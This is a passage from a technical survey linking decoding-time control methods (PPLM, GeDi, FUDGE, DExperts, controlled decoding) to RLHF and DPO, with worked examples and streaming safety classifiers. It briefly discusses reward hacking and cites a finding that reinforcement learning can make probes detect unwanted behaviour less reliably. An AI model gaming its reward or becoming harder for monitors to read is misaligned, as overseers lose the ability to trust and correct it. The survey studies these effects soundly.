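| Positive according to people | 84.4% | 13.3% |
| Positive according to a separate classifier | 78.8%* | 77.8% |
| Fluency according to people, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.31 |
| Perplexity | 46.6* | 217.3 |

\* Average over PPLM's positive and negative texts.

This result is weak evidence about RLHF in general, despite the large margin in favor of decoding-time control. The percentages come from 45 texts per system, so the human result is 38 against 6. The fine-tuned model had been trained to add 24 tokens to book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, so openings of two or three words were unlike its training inputs. That mismatch could explain its high perplexity, but so could the model having drifted too far during training.

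PPLM had other advantages. It generated several samples and kept the one its classifier scored highest, while the fine-tuned model generated only one sample for each text. In PPLM's own tests on positive and negative text, choosing among samples raised its accuracy from 39.6% to 73.7%. The models probably also differed in size. PPLM steered a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. Dathathri and colleagues list the fine-tuned model at the same size, but the code and models that Ziegler and colleagues released were for the 124-million-parameter version.

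The strangest result is that the classifier rated 77.8% of the fine-tuned model's texts as positive, while people mostly did not. The model may have learned to use happy-sounding words without producing cheerful texts, which would be reward hacking. Alternatively, raters who saw a gushing PPLM text beside a mildly pleasant one may have marked only the gushing one as positive. A fairer test would compare the two methods at equal KL divergence, using the same base model and reward.

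### Controlling proportions

A classifier judges one text at a time, so it can't detect that a model writes too few biographies of women. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, let the user set such proportions directly. For example, every text should be about sport, and half of the texts should mention a woman. Among all the distributions that meet these conditions, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. It has the form

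$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(x)}$$

where each φ is a feature of the text, such as 1 if it mentions a woman and 0 otherwise. This is the tilted distribution again, with the weighted features as the reward. The difference is that nobody has to guess the control strength, because the desired proportions determine the weights λ.

Khalifa and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies, which wrote about women in 7.4% of its biographies. Reaching 50% requires multiplying the probability of each biography of a woman by about 12.5 relative to the rest, which means a λ of about 2.5. For a condition that every text must meet, λ grows without limit, and the target becomes the base model's distribution with all the failing texts removed, which is the same distribution that rejection sampling gives.

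Knowing the target distribution isn't enough to sample from it efficiently, so Khalifa and colleagues trained a copy of the model to imitate it. Their method is therefore fine-tuning, with a target taken from controllable generation. The share of biographies about women rose to about 36%, well short of the intended 50%. When they also required every biography to be about a scientist, 74.7% were about scientists and 28.8% were about women.

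They compared their training method with that of Ziegler and colleagues, using a reward of 1 for texts that a classifier rated "very positive" and 0 for all others. In 10,000 samples, the model trained with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" 4,418 times. The tilted distribution can't explain this repetition, because it multiplies the probability of every very positive text by the same factor and so preserves their relative frequencies. One sentence could make up 44% of the output only if it already made up at least 44% of the base model's very positive texts, which it almost certainly didn't. The training must therefore have missed its target, the tilted distribution.

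The likely reason is the direction of the divergence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(*q* ‖ *p*\*), an average over the texts that the trained model generates. Good texts that it never generates don't enter that average, so a model can omit most of them with only a modest increase in the divergence and keep producing the same few. Khalifa and colleagues minimise KL(*p*\* ‖ *q*), an average over the texts in the target distribution, so every omission increases the divergence. Their model's samples were more varied, although slightly fewer of them met the conditions.

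### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explicitly connected the two lines of research. It treats the base model as a prior belief about what text looks like and the reward as evidence about which texts are wanted. The tilted distribution is the updated belief, or posterior.

They first consider reinforcement learning without the penalty, where the optimal model writes the single highest-scoring text every time. This holds even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly, so better reward models won't fix the problem. The penalty changes the goal from finding one best text to approximating a whole distribution, so it does more than compensate for a flawed reward.

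Statisticians have two main ways to approximate a posterior that they can't calculate exactly. They can fit a simpler distribution to it, which is called variational inference, or they can draw samples that approximately follow it. Korbak and colleagues show that RLHF with a KL penalty is a case of variational inference, and they classify decoding-time control methods such as rejection sampling, weighted decoding and PPLM as sampling. This confirms that the two approaches share a formula, but not that decoding-time research influenced RLHF.

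The distinction between choosing a target and approximating it also helps to sort failures. The "What???????" of See and colleagues' chatbot came from a badly chosen target, and sampling more accurately would have made it worse. The sentence about journalism came from a poor approximation to a reasonable target. Korbak and colleagues admit that their Bayesian view doesn't explain why reward during RLHF grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, as other researchers had found. It also gives little help in choosing β.

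### How DPO gets rid of *Z*

*Z* is a sum over every text that the model could possibly write, so nobody can calculate it. Decoding-time methods work around this. Weighted decoding normalises only over the next word, and PPLM needs only gradients, in which a constant disappears. Direct preference optimization avoids *Z* by a different route. Rafailov and colleagues start from the tilted distribution and solve it for the reward:

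$$r(x) = \beta\ln\frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)} + \beta\ln Z$$

They then use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of someone preferring response *x*₁ to response *x*₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \sigma\big(r(x_1) - r(x_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β ln *Z*, and the subtraction removes it:

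$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p(x_1)} - \beta\ln\frac{p^*(x_2)}{p(x_2)}\right)$$

The film example shows the cancellation at β = 1. The cheerful review's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.232, a log-ratio of 0.84, and the plain review's fell from 0.90 to 0.768, a log-ratio of −0.16. Each log-ratio is the review's reward minus ln *Z* (0.16), so ln *Z* cancels in their difference, which is exactly 1, the difference between the rewards. From this, the formula predicts that people will prefer the cheerful review 73% of the time.

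DPO substitutes the model being trained for *p*\* and adjusts its parameters to make the preferences people expressed as likely as possible. Each step raises the probability of a preferred response and lowers that of a rejected one, with larger steps for pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still presents the method through the same derivation.

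Any fine-tuned model therefore implies a reward, equal to β times the log-ratio between its probabilities and the base model's. Controllable generation research had already used log-ratios between two models to steer a third during decoding.

The first experiment in the DPO paper resembles those in the controllable generation literature. GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews positively, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF, over 22 training runs. DPO reached a higher reward at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier and DPO saw only pairs of texts that the classifier had ranked. Both methods target the same tilted distribution, so the difference came entirely from how well they approximated it.

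### Where the likeness ends

The formula is valid whether the reward is good or bad, so the source of the reward matters. PPLM's sentiment classifier learned from labelled film reviews, while a reward model learns from people's comparisons of a model's own outputs. Ziegler and colleagues used the same algorithm to train one model on the Amazon review classifier and another on human comparisons, and labellers preferred the second model in 77% of cases. Human judgement also has weaknesses. In the same work, models trained to summarise learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the copies to summaries that people had written, probably because copied sentences are quick to check.

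An attribute in PPLM also stays the same whatever the prompt. In preference fine-tuning, the prompt is an instruction, and the reward depends on whether the response follows it. The same equation still applies if the attribute is "is a good answer to this question", but a word list or a classifier with a thousand parameters can't detect that attribute, and PPLM needed little training mostly because its classifiers were that simple.

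Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that the Bayesian result describes a limit and only suggests what happens in practice. It cites measurements in which an explicit KL penalty changed little compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. The penalty raised the reward model's score, but not the true reward that the score approximates. Some later methods don't use a base model for comparison. SimPO, for example, resembles DPO but has no reference model, so the tilted distribution doesn't describe its target.

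The hardest case is behaviour that the base model hardly ever shows. Reweighting multiplies probabilities, so a response with a probability of zero stays at zero, but a very rare response can become common. Raising one from a probability of one in a million to one half takes a factor of about a million but a KL divergence of only about 6.2, and Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 in their sentiment training. A typical KL budget therefore doesn't rule out such a change, but the response is hard to find. Rejection sampling would need a million drafts on average, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen a response that is never sampled.

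Developers partly solve this by changing the starting point, *p*. RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on good responses, and *p* is the resulting model. The tilted distribution therefore describes only the last part of the process, because *p* already reflects what the model learned from the demonstrations. Most decoding-time methods had no equivalent of this fine-tuning step.

### Changes inside the model

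Two models can produce nearly the same texts through different computations, and the tilted distribution specifies only the texts. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They applied six kinds of preference training to three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Before and after training, they fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to the hidden states to see how easily the probes could tell preferred responses from rejected ones.

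PPO and SimPO left the probes about as accurate as before. Two newer methods, KTO and GRPO, made the preferred and rejected responses easier to tell apart. DPO and ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning, made them harder to tell apart in two of the three models. The outputs mostly did not reflect these changes. On a conversation test scored out of 10, the Qwen model got 7.35 before training and between 7.28 and 7.39 after five of the six methods. The sixth, ORPO, lowered Qwen's score to 5.41 and the Llama model's from 6.33 to 2.12.

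PPO and DPO have the same target in theory, so their different effects suggest that we can infer little from the formula about how a model will come to satisfy it. The evidence is limited because all three models had already been instruction-tuned, some methods used different versions of the preference data, and the same method often affected different model families differently. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it.

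For safety, decoding-time control and preference training differ most in how they affect the model itself. A method that adjusts only the logits leaves the hidden states for any given text unchanged, so a monitor that reads the base model's hidden states should keep working, and switching the control off restores the original model. Preference training guarantees neither. Sinha and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed a model's internal states so that probes detected unwanted behaviour less reliably, even though the behaviour seemed to improve.

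## Predicting the finished text from its beginning

The tilted distribution assigns probabilities to finished texts, but a language model generates one token at a time. To handle this, a system can generate several finished texts and choose among them, or estimate how an unfinished text will turn out.

### Choosing among finished texts

Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of *n* complete responses, is the simplest way to use a discriminator or reward model. In the earlier film example, the base model generates the cheerful review with probability 0.1, so best-of-n returns it unless all *n* responses are plain.

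| Drafts | Probability of the cheerful review | KL divergence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 2.03 | 2.43 |

For any reward, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses this bound to compare best-of-n with trained models. The bound grows logarithmically with *n*, so even 30 drafts keep the output fairly close to the base model. Best-of-n also comes close to the tilted distribution. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that best-of-n asymptotically optimises the same KL-penalised reward as RLHF.

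Generating thirty drafts takes thirty times the computation of generating one, and the user sees nothing until the program has finished and compared them all. Drawing very many samples also tends to turn up drafts that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

### GeDi: a class probability for every token

Scoring each candidate for the next token avoids generating whole drafts and then discarding them. But a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and an ordinary classifier would have to process the text once for each candidate.

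Krause and colleagues avoided this in GeDi by using a language model as the classifier. They trained a small model on labelled texts, with the label in front, so that it predicts the next token given that the text is positive or given that it is negative. At each step the program runs it once with each label. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text so far, including the candidate token, belongs to the wanted class *c* and not to its opposite *c̄*:

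$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c) + P(\bar c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid \bar c)}$$

Suppose the two classes are equally likely and the text so far is neutral.

| Next token | Probability with the positive label | With the negative label | Probability that the text is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| cinematic | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| awful | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

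Two runs of the small model fill in this table for the whole vocabulary. A model trained on film reviews gives the word "cinematic" too high a probability under both labels, but the division cancels the excess, so GeDi can control sentiment without turning every text into a film review.

The program raises the class probability to a power above 1 and multiplies it by the base model's probability for the token. Krause and colleagues also remove candidates with a low class probability and scale down the evidence as the text gets longer, though neither step follows from Bayes' rule. Without this scaling, a long text could push the class probability so close to 0 or 1 that one more token would hardly change it.

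GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token on its own, 0.095 with GeDi (about 60% longer) and 3.116 with PPLM (about 52 times as long). When Krause and colleagues had people rate continuations of 50 book openings, GeDi controlled sentiment slightly better than PPLM.

GeDi's class probability is already a kind of forecast. If the small model predicted its training data perfectly, the probability would equal the share of positive texts among the labelled texts that begin with the same words. However, this share reflects how film reviews continue, and the base model may continue those words differently.

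### FUDGE: labelling every beginning

Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's classifier directly to predict a finished text's label from its beginning. They take a text with a known label, cut it off after each token and give each of the resulting beginnings the label of the whole text. A formal sentence of 20 tokens becomes 20 training examples labelled "formal", one of which contains only the first token. A single token is weak evidence of formality, but over many texts the classifier learns how often texts with similar beginnings turn out to be formal.

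During generation, the program multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by the classifier's estimate:

$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\,P(a \mid x_{1:i})$$

If the estimates are exact, this token-by-token rule gives exactly the distribution of the base model's texts that have the attribute. The reason is that the chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after it, so normalising means dividing by *P*(*a* | *x*₁:ᵢ₋₁). Multiplied along the whole text, these factors cancel except at the two ends:

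$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\,\frac{P(a \mid x_{1:i})}{P(a \mid x_{1:i-1})} = p(x)\,\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a)}$$

The right-hand side is Bayes' rule for the finished text. In practice the classifier makes errors, and to save time FUDGE considers only the base model's 200 most likely tokens.

### What happens without look-ahead

Suppose a text begins with token A or token B, and the base model chooses each half the time. The text reaches a good ending with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. Exact look-ahead multiplies each token's probability by its chance of a good ending, which gives 0.45 for A and 0.05 for B, so it picks A 90% of the time.

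A scorer that evaluates only the text so far penalizes neither token and picks each half the time. At the next step it can evaluate the endings, so it forces a good one.

| Text | Base model | Exact look-ahead | No look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A, bad ending | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| B, good ending | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B, bad ending | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

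Both methods always produce a good ending, so they would score equally on a test that measured only control. But without look-ahead, half the outputs are a text that the base model writes 5% of the time. Control without look-ahead produces unlikely text because it doesn't correct course until an unlikely token is the only way to reach a good ending.

FUDGE's output contains a small example of planning. It had to complete a couplet with a line of exactly ten syllables that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

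### The couplet test

That line comes from Yang and Klein's hardest test. They gave each system the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The system had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending on 10 million samples from GPT-2 Medium, and added up the predictors' log-probabilities during generation. The samples contained essentially no correct couplets.

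| System | Correct couplets | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unmodified | 0% | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned on similar inputs | 21% | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0% | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 45% | 333.8 |

Shakespeare's score mainly reflects how narrow the automatic checker was. The result still shows that a forecast can control a property that depends on the whole line, and that it did so better than fine-tuning. Some of FUDGE's higher perplexity is unavoidable, because GPT-2 assigns low probability to a correct couplet.

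PPLM's score of zero is weaker evidence for look-ahead than it seems. Yang and Klein found that PPLM's metre and rhyme predictors were very poor, and they suspect that the base model's last hidden layer doesn't encode either in an easily readable form. With predictors that poor, better look-ahead would not have helped.

### From FUDGE to a value function

In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the average reward a system can expect from its current position. For a language model, the position is an unfinished text, and the reward arrives when the text is complete. If the reward is 1 for a text with the attribute and 0 for any other, the average reward is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. FUDGE's classifier estimates this probability, so it is a value function for a yes-or-no reward.

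Mudgal and colleagues proved a more general version of this in 2024. They trained a scorer to predict the final reward from every beginning, as FUDGE does, and showed that under certain conditions this training leads to the value function. In the example above, nine out of ten texts that start with A are labeled 1 and the rest 0. A scorer given only A minimizes its squared error by predicting 0.9, so it learns the average label.

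The training texts need to come from the base model, because otherwise the scorer learns how other writers would continue the text. In the couplet test, Yang and Klein trained on GPT-2's own output.

In controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues multiply each token's probability by the exponential of the scaled value, which maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty at each token. They acknowledge that this objective differs from RLHF's, which applies to the whole text. Sampling exactly from the tilted distribution requires taking the exponential of the reward before averaging over the possible endings.

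The order of averaging and exponentiating matters when the rewards of the possible endings vary a lot. Suppose one beginning always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to 4 one time in five and to 0 otherwise. With a scale of 1, controlled decoding slightly favours the first, because its average reward is 1 against 0.8. The tilted distribution uses the average of the exponentials, which is 2.7 for the first and 11.7 for the second, so it favours the second by more than four to one.

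*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses the second kind of average. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many unfinished texts in parallel, regularly copying the promising ones and dropping the others. A "twist" function scores how promising each unfinished text is, and the optimal twist is the expected value of the weight that the finished text will receive. For the tilted distribution, this weight is the exponential of the scaled reward. For a yes-or-no attribute, the weight is 1 or 0, so the optimal twist is the probability that FUDGE's classifier estimates.

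### Controlled decoding by the block

Mudgal and colleagues also used the value function for blockwise decoding, in which the program draws *K* short continuations from the base model, keeps the one with the highest value and continues from there. This is best-of-n sampling applied to a few dozen tokens at a time.

The main test in "Controlled Decoding from Language Models" rewarded a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family for writing longer replies in Reddit conversations. Length can be measured directly, so the reward could not be wrong. Blockwise decoding with *K* = 6 reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50, with roughly an eighth of the sampling. Guiding the model one token at a time did less well, but it still gave a better balance of reward and divergence than DPO or reinforcement learning.

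When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token control barely improved on the other methods. Blockwise decoding helped substantially but didn't match best-of-n. One likely reason is that the value functions' forecasts were not accurate enough. Given pairs of finished responses that people had compared, the value functions picked the preferred response about 63% of the time, while the reward model they had learned from did so 71% of the time. Choosing between whole blocks may also tolerate forecasting errors better, since every block is fluent text from the base model and the scorer only has to rank a few of them.

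A value function trained for one model worked about as well as best-of-n on larger PaLM 2 models, without retraining. The theory doesn't guarantee this, because the larger models continue texts differently. Developers could also combine the value functions for several rewards and change the weight given to each one during use. Mudgal and colleagues did this to keep replies from getting longer as they became more helpful, but they lost some of the gain in helpfulness.

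### Ordinary reward models on unfinished text

Training a value function takes extra work, and many developers already have a reward model. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies that model to the unfinished response, using the reward as the feature in weighted decoding. At each step, the program appends each of the 10 most likely tokens to the text and adds the weighted reward for the result to the base model's score for that token.

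On a standard set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, ARGS raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's responses by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts and judged ARGS at least as good as greedy decoding in 64.33% of cases.

These numbers overstate the improvement, because the reward model that measured it had also guided the text. Greedy decoding is also a weak baseline, since its output is repetitive. In one of the paper's examples, a question about how many strings of Christmas lights to connect appears three times in the output. Against ordinary top-k sampling, ARGS won or tied in 54.33% of cases and lost the other 45.67%. Because the first figure includes ties, ARGS may have lost more often than it won.

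A more basic problem with the method is that the reward model is trained on finished responses, so its score for an unfinished one need not match the expected final reward. Khanov and colleagues found that the average reward rose with the weight up to a point and then fell. They suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward over the quality of the whole response, which is the failure in the example with A and B.

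Khanov and colleagues contrast ARGS with reward-augmented decoding, which Deng and Raffel published in 2023. Reward-augmented decoding trains its reward model with a squared error accumulated over the text, so it resembles FUDGE and controlled decoding more closely. Because the reward model processes text from left to right, it can reuse earlier computation when a new token is added.

*GenARM* (2024) further reduces the computation needed for scoring. According to *PARM* (2025), GenARM's reward model is a language model, and the reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under this model. One run therefore scores every possible next token, as in GeDi. Developers train the reward model on comparisons between responses, so they don't need labels for individual tokens.

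### Reward-guided decoding in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on the GenARM approach handles several goals at once. GenARM combines separately trained reward models using weights the user chooses. PARM represents the different preferences in a single reward model, and *UniARM* (2026) develops this further.

Two methods from October 2025 use rewards for longer pieces of text. Kanai and colleagues add random noise to the base model's last hidden state before each token and generate a batch of complete responses. They then shift the noise towards the values that produced high rewards and repeat the process. Unlike best-of-n, this method uses the rewards from one batch to improve the next. It reached higher rewards than best-of-n with the same number of samples. It also did better than an earlier method that trained a value function on data from 349,000 prompts.

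Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, asked where in a response the search effort should go. Their method draws more candidates for earlier blocks, for example six, three, two and one for four blocks instead of three for each. They tested eight open models on film reviews, school mathematics and two harmlessness datasets. With the same computing budget, the method beat best-of-30 in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and task. On mathematics, Mistral-7B's win rate against its own unguided answers was 77% with the method and 54% with best-of-30. Some of the other differences were only one or two percentage points, which is within the noise for about 300 prompts.

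Searching hardest at the beginning also worked better than searching evenly throughout, and searching hardest at the end worked worst. This fits the example with A and B, where the first token largely determines how the text will end and a later search can only choose among the remaining continuations.

### Safety classifiers that score a response as it is written

Chat services usually show a response while the model is still writing it. A safety check on the finished response comes too late to stop the user from seeing unsafe text, and holding the response back until the check makes the user wait. Developers therefore want classifiers that can judge an unfinished response, as FUDGE's classifier does.

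Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe such a safeguard at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. The output classifier is a fine-tuned language model with an added "value head" that gives a harm score at every token. The system stops the response if the score exceeds a threshold.

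The training follows exactly the same principle as FUDGE. For each example, Sharma and colleagues add up the classifier's errors over all beginnings of the text, using the finished text's label as the correct answer for each one. The match isn't evidence of borrowing, since predicting an eventual outcome from an early position is standard in reinforcement learning. FUDGE uses its predictions to change which token comes next, while this classifier leaves the probabilities alone and can only stop the text.

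A system can't take back its decision to stop a response, so one high score matters more than many low ones. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace the score at each token with the highest score so far, later in training.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predict, Don't React* that giving every beginning the finished text's label marks harmless openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever an unsafe response starts with them. This objection is only partly convincing, because safe responses start with the same words and a classifier trained on both learns the average label. It is stronger for longer beginnings, which usually appear only once in the training data, so their label reflects just one possible ending.

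StreamGuard uses four language models to sample 16 continuations of a text's beginning. A safety classifier scores each continuation, and StreamGuard learns to predict the average score. If half of the possible endings are harmful, one continuation's label is always off by 0.5, while the average of 16 labels is typically off by about 0.13. StreamGuard is explicitly a value function that predicts harm instead of reward.

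Anthropic's next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), moved away from such prediction. Cunningham and colleagues consider two conversations that start with the same harmless text, and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training pushes the score for the shared beginning towards 0.5. That would be the correct forecast for FUDGE, but Cunningham and colleagues want the classifier to judge the beginning by its own content, which is harmless.

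They therefore keep the final label but weight the error at each token by the exponential of the classifier's logit for harm. A token with a logit of −3 counts about 1/400 as much as one with a logit of 3, so calling a harmless opening harmless adds almost nothing to the total error. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation still adds a lot. They also average the logits over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't stop a response.

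This classifier is a linear probe on the hidden states of the model it protects. Anthropic points out in *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a less technical account, that the model computes these states anyway, so using them takes almost no extra compute. When the probe's score is high, the system passes the conversation to a separate classifier that uses more compute and combines the two scores.

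Other streaming classifiers use labels for individual tokens. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents an open model that rates each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes how its developers located the point where a response becomes unsafe. They sampled continuations from every beginning of the response, looked for the shortest beginning whose continuations were mostly unsafe, and had a language model confirm the result.

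| System | Training target for an unfinished response |
|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | Label of the finished response |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Label of the whole conversation, with little weight on tokens that look harmless |
| StreamGuard | Average harm score of 16 sampled continuations |
| Qwen3Guard (streaming version) | Safe until the first unsafe token |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Safe until the passage that makes the response unsafe |

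Lenin and colleagues, who developed HaloGuard, found that good labels are not enough if the training texts all follow the same pattern. In their first training set, 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well by judging the user's prompt and ignoring the response. When tested on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. They then trained it further on about 106,000 responses designed to correct this, including many that start out safe and become harmful partway through.

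## Adding and subtracting the predictions of small models

GeDi uses a small language model to estimate which class a text belongs to. DExperts, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead adds the predictions of small models directly to those of the base model. Researchers later used the same method to give a large model the effects of preference fine-tuning without training it.

### The DExperts formula

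DExperts runs three language models on the same text: the base model, an expert fine-tuned on text with the wanted attribute, and an anti-expert fine-tuned on text with the unwanted one. If *z*, *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are their logits for the next token, the new probabilities are

$$\text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

where α is the control strength. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so the formula can also take this form:

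$$\tilde P(x_t) \propto P(x_t)\left(\frac{P^+(x_t)}{P^-(x_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the base model is choosing between two tokens.

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Expert | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Anti-expert | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Expert divided by anti-expert | 0.5 | 3 |
| Result with α = 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Result with α = 2 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The expert only mildly prefers the second token. Most of the change comes from the anti-expert's strong preference for the first.

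Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A model trained on toxic comments assigns a higher probability to "her" than to "his" as the next word. A list of banned words would miss this, because neither word is offensive.

The ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's has no upper limit, so a nonsensical token can get a large boost even when both models give it a tiny probability. If the expert gives it one in a million and the anti-expert gives it one in a billion, the ratio is a thousand. DExperts therefore applies nucleus sampling to the base model first and reweights only the tokens that remain.

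### Why the expert and anti-expert share a domain

For detoxification, Liu and colleagues trained both small models on comments from the same public collection. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic.

Online comments have a distinctive vocabulary, whether or not they are toxic. As in GeDi, the division cancels what the two small models share, leaving mostly the difference between toxic and harmless comments.

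In a second version, the base model also serves as the expert. The ratio then compares ordinary web text with toxic comments, so it penalises harmless words just because they are common in comments.

The table shows the RealToxicityPrompts results, with α = 2 for DExperts. Liu and colleagues calculated the average maximum toxicity by taking the highest classifier score among each prompt's 25 continuations and averaging these scores over the prompts.

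| System | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.45 |
| PPLM* | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.58 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.61 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.02 |
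| DExperts, small models | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.20 |
| DExperts, large models | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 |

\* On 1,000 of the prompts.

The non-toxic expert alone barely reduces toxicity, so most of the reduction comes from the contrast with the anti-expert. The anti-expert-only version reduces toxicity slightly more than GeDi, but its perplexity is twice that of GPT-2 and its continuations are less varied.

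The smallest pair of models, with 124 million parameters each, steered the 774-million-parameter base model as effectively as a pair as large as the base model, but the text was less fluent. The large pair also worked on GPT-3 Ada, whose average maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293 despite the limit of 100 tokens. The version trained on only about 650 comments roughly matched GeDi.

Human raters found a smaller difference than the classifier scores showed. In pairwise comparisons on 120 prompts, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and found the two equally fluent. One reason is that the automatic measure takes the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters compared continuations drawn at random, most of which were probably harmless from either system.

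### From detoxification to preference fine-tuning

The formula works with any two models that share a vocabulary. Suppose the anti-expert is a small pretrained model and the expert is the same model after preference fine-tuning. The equation behind DPO then gives, for a complete response *y*,

$$\ln\frac{P^+(y)}{P^-(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \ln Z$$

The log-ratio is the reward implied by the fine-tuning, divided by β, minus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Substituting it into the DExperts formula gives

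$$\tilde P(y) \propto P(y)\,e^{\alpha r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the tilted distribution of the large base model, with a reward that the small model learned. Raising α has the same effect as lowering β.

Because the program normalises after every token, it only approximates this distribution. The approximation is exact if α is 1 and the base model is identical to the anti-expert, because the two then cancel and leave only the fine-tuned model.

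### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) reached the formula from this direction in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. All five authors had worked on DPO, and they wanted to find out which abilities come from pretraining and which from fine-tuning. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, takes the predictions of a pretrained model of one size and adds the change that fine-tuning caused in the predictions of a model of another size.

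In one of their examples, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small fine-tuned model correctly predicts that the answer is a place but can't predict which one. The large pretrained model can predict the right place but may give the year of birth instead. The following invented probabilities show how the sum combines the two.

| | Paris (correct) | Another city | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
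| Small pretrained model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Small fine-tuned model | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Large pretrained model | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Large model × ratio | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0.05 |

Both small models prefer the wrong city, so the division removes their error and leaves only the preference for a place over a year.

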